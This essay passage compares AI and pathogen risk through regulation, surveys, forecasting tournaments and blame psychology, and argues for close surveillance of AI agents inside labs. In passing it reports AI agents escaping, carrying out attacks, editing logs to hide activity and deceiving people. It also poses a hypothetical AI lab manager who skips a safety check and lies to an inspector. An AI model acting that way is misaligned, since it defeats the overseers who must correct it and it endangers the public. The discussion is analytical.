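The US federal government relies on a nonbinding agreement that President Trump reached with the heads of leading AI companies in September 2026. The agreement supports outside auditors and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that Trump's AI task force, at its first meeting in October, agreed to develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches and did not discuss any new laws. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that by its November 12 meeting,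 the task force was working on national standards for reporting safety incidents.

| | Binding on developers | Duty to report incidents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Yes | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
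| US federal government | No | Standards in preparation | None under the accord |
| Australia | Planned | Planned, with a time limit | Planned, possibly including criminal penalties |

None of the four requires a company to get permission before training a powerful model. In that respect, they treat AI much less strictly than the United States treats the 1918 influenza virus.

They also differ over how to get companies to report incidents. Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time. The American task force also wants regulators to hold back, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks. A Bloomberg report, relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن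 السيبراني*, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

A hospital that had reasonable defences and lost to a new kind of attacker deserves some sympathy. But when a developer's own agent carried out the attack, the developer is the only party that the fear of punishment can still influence. Some leniency for prompt reports makes sense, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects only punishment may stop searching. But a developer that waits a month to report what it knows should not get the same treatment as one that reports the next day.

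### Watching people and watching machines

Bostrom's remedies for dangerous individuals go much further than any of these laws. His mild ones would reduce particular risks. For example, laboratories could vet and monitor their staff, and governments could limit DNA production to a few closely watched suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such measures fail if the dangerous materials are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are in his story of easy nukes.

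For that case, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings in real time. If someone seems to be acting suspiciously, an officer looks at the pictures and can send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

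He acknowledges the dangers of such a system. It could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority crush everyone who lives differently. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. Every country would need the system, because one careless country could let a pandemic start, and a world authority strong enough to insist on it could itself be taken over by people who would abuse its power.

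Surveillance does much less harm when its target is an AI rather than a person. A developer can record everything an agent does without invading its privacy, unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. Mistakes also do less harm. Locking up a hundred innocent people to stop one murderer would be monstrous, but shelving a hundred harmless models to stop one dangerous one would mainly cost money, though it could also delay new medicines. There are also far fewer places to watch, because the largest models run in a limited number of data centres.

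Monitoring an AI intrudes on people's privacy when the AI is working for them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a company that records everything its AI does records all of that too. Monitoring the AI to catch a person who wants help with a weapon means monitoring its users, so most of Bostrom's worries about surveillance apply. Limiting AI to a few approved suppliers would make it easier to watch, but would also give those companies, and any government that controlled them, a great deal of power over everyone else.

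The case for close surveillance is strongest inside the AI companies, where agents are trained and tested. This work involves little private information from outsiders, and the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and the escape that led to OpenAI's September pause all began during it. Outside inspectors could watch it around the clock without making anyone wear a monitoring device.

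## Why people judge the two risks differently

American law treats a freezer of influenza virus far more strictly than it treats a powerful AI. Surveys don't clearly show whether people fear pathogens or AI more, so the legal difference may not reflect a difference in fear.

In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine things that might end the human race. About two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and about the same share were concerned about world war. The figure was 53 per cent for a pandemic and 46 per cent for AI. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) called the AI figure surprisingly high. But a pandemic can start without anyone causing it, and Covid-19 was recent, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence of how people regard someone who would use a virus to kill.

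Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025) asked about threats closer to that of a person who could cause mass death. It found that 52.3 per cent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of biological warfare and 49.9 per cent of a terrorist attack. Almost as many, 49.2 per cent, feared that AI would replace workers, but someone who fears for his job isn't necessarily afraid that AI will kill him.

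People may also tell a pollster that AI could end humanity without treating it as something to act on. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or around one in 13 of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the share of voters in general who made AI a priority. The rest may think extinction is far off or that voting can't prevent it, or they may have said "likely" just to express unease.

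Even the size of people's risk estimates depends on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that in the institute's public survey, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The reader suggested that percentages make people think of ordinary events, such as a party winning an election, while odds make them think of lotteries. Someone who considers extinction possible but very unlikely might therefore write "1 per cent" on one form and "one in a million" on another. A gap of a few percentage points between estimates for AI and pandemics looks unimportant compared with the difference between the two answer formats.

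### What forecasters thought

The institute tried to get more considered answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to make forecasts and persuade each other. The forecasts are dated, since participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The medians below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

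| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought AI was a little under three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. They seem to have believed that a pathogen would nearly always leave survivors and that an AI might not, a distinction the specialists did not make.

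The specialists' figures are shaky. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the final questions about pathogens, in a survey without discussion, because the organizers didn't want participants to write down dangerous ideas. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. But Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, so the ranking doesn't depend on those seven people.

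The forecasters' answers about specific attacks are hard to reconcile with their answers about catastrophe. The median biosecurity expert expected that no use of a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The extra 50 years explain some of the difference. Williams also suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to catastrophe, or that some had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing the pathogen.

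Hadshar reports that the superforecasters thought extinction by AI very unlikely, but still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, apparently because they thought the problem was underfunded. Many voters, by contrast, think extinction likely but rank AI below other issues. How probable people think a risk is and how much they want done about it are separate questions, so a comparison with a murderer could affect only one of them.

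Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Some people expect worse outcomes in general, so the participants did not divide into one group that feared machines and another that feared people.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. But participants who did better on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run, so the results give little help in deciding whose extinction forecasts to believe.

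More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, as it did in the tournament. With rapid progress, AI accounts for about two thirds of the risk from all causes. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. A terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen would belong in both rows of the tournament's table, and it would then make little sense to ask which risk is larger.

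In the same survey, the public was less worried about AI than experts and superforecasters were. The median member of the public gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent.

### What people see in a machine

A popular explanation for the different reactions is that people see intent in a person but not in a machine. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which about 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents judged which of two characters was more capable of, say, feeling pain or making plans. Their answers varied mostly along two dimensions, which the psychologists called experience (capacities such as hunger, fear, rage and desire)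 and agency (self-control, memory, planning and thought). Respondents credited the robot with some agency but almost no experience.

People partly accept that a machine can plan, but they don't think it can feel the rage and desire they expect in a mass murderer. If an AI can cause deaths without malice, the lack of those feelings is little reassurance, because its ability to plan is the reason for concern.

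Kurt Gray and Wegner followed this up in 2012 with an experiment in which a few dozen people read about a powerful new computer. They found it more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan, although the ability to plan seems more relevant to how dangerous it would be. But the study measured eeriness rather than fear of being killed, and a small study of an imaginary computer can't show much about how people would assess a real threat.

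Doubts about an AI's motives explain only part of the difference. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll of people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent. Of these, 35 per cent said an AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity, and 34 per cent said it couldn't. The most common reason, which 61 per cent gave, was that something else would destroy civilization before AI could.

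### How people assign blame

People also judge humans and machines by different standards after something goes wrong. For experiments published in 2021, César Hidalgo and colleagues wrote dozens of scenarios in two versions, one with a person and one with a machine. They showed them to nearly 6,000 Americans, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario. Participants generally judged people by their intentions and machines by their results. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching, and either a politician or an algorithm gambles on a plan to save everyone instead of choosing a safer plan to save some. When the gamble failed, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician.

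Someone who follows this pattern might be very afraid of a would-be murderer who has done nothing yet, because of his intentions, but hardly worry about an AI until it has hurt someone. This is a guess, because Hidalgo's scenarios mostly concern accidents and unfair decisions, where the harm is limited and has already happened. People would need to judge an AI that could start a pandemic before it did so.

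In 2020 experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than they blamed the human. Awad's team worried that the public would therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

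This result is relevant when an attacker uses an AI to kill people and the AI should have refused to help. If people react as they did to the car, they will direct most of their anger at the attacker and may overlook the company whose safeguards failed. The difference in blame might be even greater here, because the attacker intends to kill, whereas a driver who fails to brake has made a mistake. That difference might also be fair. Blaming the attacker more doesn't excuse the company, and a government can punish the attacker and still regulate the company.

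### Dread, memory and daily use

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has studied risk since the 1970s, found that people don't judge dangers by the number of deaths alone. In a 1979 study, he and his colleagues had four groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The 40 members of the League of Women Voters and the 30 students both ranked nuclear power first, while the 15 risk experts ranked it twentieth.

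In later work on 81 hazards, Slovic found that two qualities explained much of the pattern. He called one dread, which people feel most about dangers that are catastrophic, fatal and out of their control. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to restrict it.

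An engineered plague and a hostile AI are both dreadful, but AI is probably less familiar, since everyone has been ill. On Slovic's account, people should fear AI at least as much as a plague. YouGov's respondents feared it less, although the comparison isn't exact because Slovic's students rated technologies and YouGov asked about extinction. Perhaps AI feels familiar to people who use a chatbot every day, even if a system that could kill them would be nothing like it.

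Part of the difference may come from how easily people can picture each risk. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it, and they seem to think it less likely if they can't. In an experiment that Steven Sherman and colleagues published in 1985, students read about an invented disease, and some of them tried to imagine catching it. Compared with students who only read the description, those who tried to imagine the disease thought it more likely if the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches, and less likely if the symptoms were vague and strange. Somebody who tries to picture an AI takeover and can't may likewise conclude that it won't happen, even though being hard to picture doesn't make it unlikely.

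Surveys about real events fit this. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index*, which tracks how people in several large countries rate dozens of risks, found that fear of radical Islamic terrorism surged after the Hamas attacks on Israel, mostly in Europe and North America. Fear of a future pandemic fell as Covid-19 faded. The *Munich Security Index 2025* shows that a year later, fear of terrorism had dropped in most countries too. An attack is a reason to revise one's estimate of the risk of terrorism, but the chance of an engineered pandemic surely didn't fall because people had stopped talking about the last natural one.

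The benefits of a technology also affect how risky people think it is, which is harder to defend. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues reported that students who read about the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives tended to rate the risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. They seemed to judge both risks and benefits from a general feeling about the technology. AI writes people's emails, while a virus in a freezer has no visible benefit for anybody, so the same habit could make AI seem safer than it is.

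Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that more Americans were using AI, but their opinion of it had got worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if daily use simply made people more relaxed about AI. It doesn't refute the laboratory result, because people might have soured on AI even faster without using it, and many of their complaints concerned jobs and education rather than catastrophe. But it does count against the claim that the public is complacent because it likes its chatbots.

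### Whether the films are to blame

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists an objection that many people feel but don't state: the danger sounds too much like fiction, it makes a good story, and the people who talk about it don't seem respectable. Writers on AI often blame films for this reaction.

Films can't be the whole explanation for why people judge the two risks differently, because there are also many films about plagues and the madmen who release them, and people still believe in plagues. Films also don't reliably make a danger seem unreal. After the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which an ice age arrives within days, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans and found that those who had seen it were more concerned about climate change than those who hadn't. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, but there was no sign that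 its absurd plot had made climate change seem ridiculous.

Plagues have a real history as well as a fictional one, while AI takeovers have happened only in fiction. Someone who watches a film about an epidemic can compare it with Covid-19 or the anthrax letters, but until recently someone who watched a film about killer robots had nothing else to go on. The right response is to look for evidence outside films. A danger's appeal as a film subject explains why people have heard of it, but doesn't make it more or less likely.

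### The same laboratory with a person or an AI in charge

Suppose a company runs an automated laboratory that lawfully holds a dangerous virus. Dr Marsh, who is in charge, skips a safety check to meet a deadline and lies to an inspector about it. Now suppose an AI is in charge instead and does the same for the same reason. The virus, locks and inspector are identical. In each case, the company must decide whether to leave Dr Marsh or the AI in charge.

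This role is plausible for the AI, since one of the agents in the AI Security Institute's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Some readers will still feel that Marsh betrayed a trust while the AI only malfunctioned. Others will forgive Marsh, who has a human face and looks tired, but want the AI switched off. Neither reaction justifies deciding the two cases differently. A difference between Marsh and the AI would do so only if it changed how likely the virus is to escape, how many people it would kill, what the company loses by removing the culprit, or how well a milder remedy would work.

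Precedent is a good reason to judge the two risks differently. Many employees have lied to inspectors to meet a deadline, and hardly any of them have later released a virus, so the company can reasonably warn Marsh and watch her more closely. It has no such record for the AI. The missing record doesn't prove that the AI is more dangerous, but because nobody can recall a released virus, it is a reason to suspend the AI until someone finds out why it lied.

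The forecasters in Williams's account disagreed about what counts as a precedent. Most counted only biological attacks that had killed enough people to qualify, and for most of their questions there were none. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or attackers who would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. People judging AI risk face the same choice. They will find no precedent for an AI takeover if they count only deaths, but several if they include agents that deceived people to finish a task, though these are precedents for deception and not for killing.

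Benefits also pass the test, as long as people weigh them against the risk and don't let them lower their estimate of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect large gains in health and income from AI. If the same model runs 500 laboratories that develop vaccines, suspending it everywhere would sacrifice far more benefit than sending Marsh home. But its lie also casts doubt on its work in all 500, which makes the lie more alarming than if the model ran only one.

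The restraints on Marsh and the AI also differ. Marsh has a career to lose and colleagues who know her, while the company can test the AI on thousands of similar temptations before putting it back to work. If those tests were reliable, the company might reasonably trust the retrained AI sooner than it would trust Marsh.

Intent is a good reason to judge the two risks differently only if it helps predict what the person or the AI will do next. Marsh's intent matters because someone who lied to hide a theft is more likely to release the virus than someone who lied to get home on time. The AI's intent matters for the same reason. If the same goal would lead it to lie again, the fact that it meant no harm is no more comforting than it would be for a person. Whether the culprit deserves punishment affects what should happen to Marsh afterwards, but not who should hold the key tonight.

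It is harder to say whether dread justifies judging the two risks differently. Slovic thought that ordinary people's fears often reflect things that experts' death counts miss, such as whether the people at risk agreed to it. Consent is a fair consideration, but it applies equally to both versions of this example, because the neighbours consented to neither. Unfamiliarity matters mostly for the same reason as the lack of precedents. It justifies caution and further testing, and people go wrong only when they treat an unknown probability as either very high or zero.

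Researchers could test the example by giving each version to a different random group, as Hidalgo's team did, because someone who saw both might answer consistently just to avoid looking foolish. Other groups could read versions that add the 500 laboratories or a test record. If people still judged Marsh and the AI differently when all the facts matched, they would be reacting to Marsh being a person. They would be reasoning much as they should if their judgments differed only when the facts did.

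### Whether a comparison changes anyone's mind

People who compare AI with a murderer usually hope to persuade somebody, but the tournament suggests that this is hard. Its participants had four months and a financial incentive, yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other side's views much. The researchers think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed, which is easier to do when a forecast won't be checked for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

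The format may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. Participants exchanged written comments, often with strangers and after long delays, and one of them said he couldn't remember ever changing his mind that way. Another would wait more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out. Still, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in 2023, the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. A single comparison is unlikely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold between people who have thought about the question for years.

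The analogy itself might affect how people judge AI risk, but the evidence on metaphors is mixed. In a 2011 experiment, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a report about crime in an invented city. Readers were more likely to recommend policing and punishment if the report described crime as a beast, and more likely to recommend investigating causes and pursuing social reform if it described crime as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues later found no effect of the metaphor in a series of similar experiments, so it is unclear how much a single word can shift opinion. None of these experiments concerned AI or compared it with someone who holds a pathogen.

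The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has studied how comparisons influence policy rather than individual readers. In a 2023 review, he collected 55 analogies used for AI and traced how analogies can shape a technology at several stages, from what engineers try to build to how judges apply old laws to it. He drew on internet law cases in which the choice of analogy affected the rules, and warned lawmakers against adopting an analogy without considering its consequences. His cases are good evidence that analogies can matter in court, where a judge has to decide which existing rule covers a new thing, but weaker evidence about the public, since most people never have to make that decision.

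A direct test would give some readers a plain argument that AI could cause mass death, and others the same argument with a comparison to a person who could release a virus. It should then ask both groups how likely they think the danger is and what they want done about it. A quarter of American voters already say AI is likely to end humanity but don't count it among their top two issues, and making them more frightened might not change their priorities.
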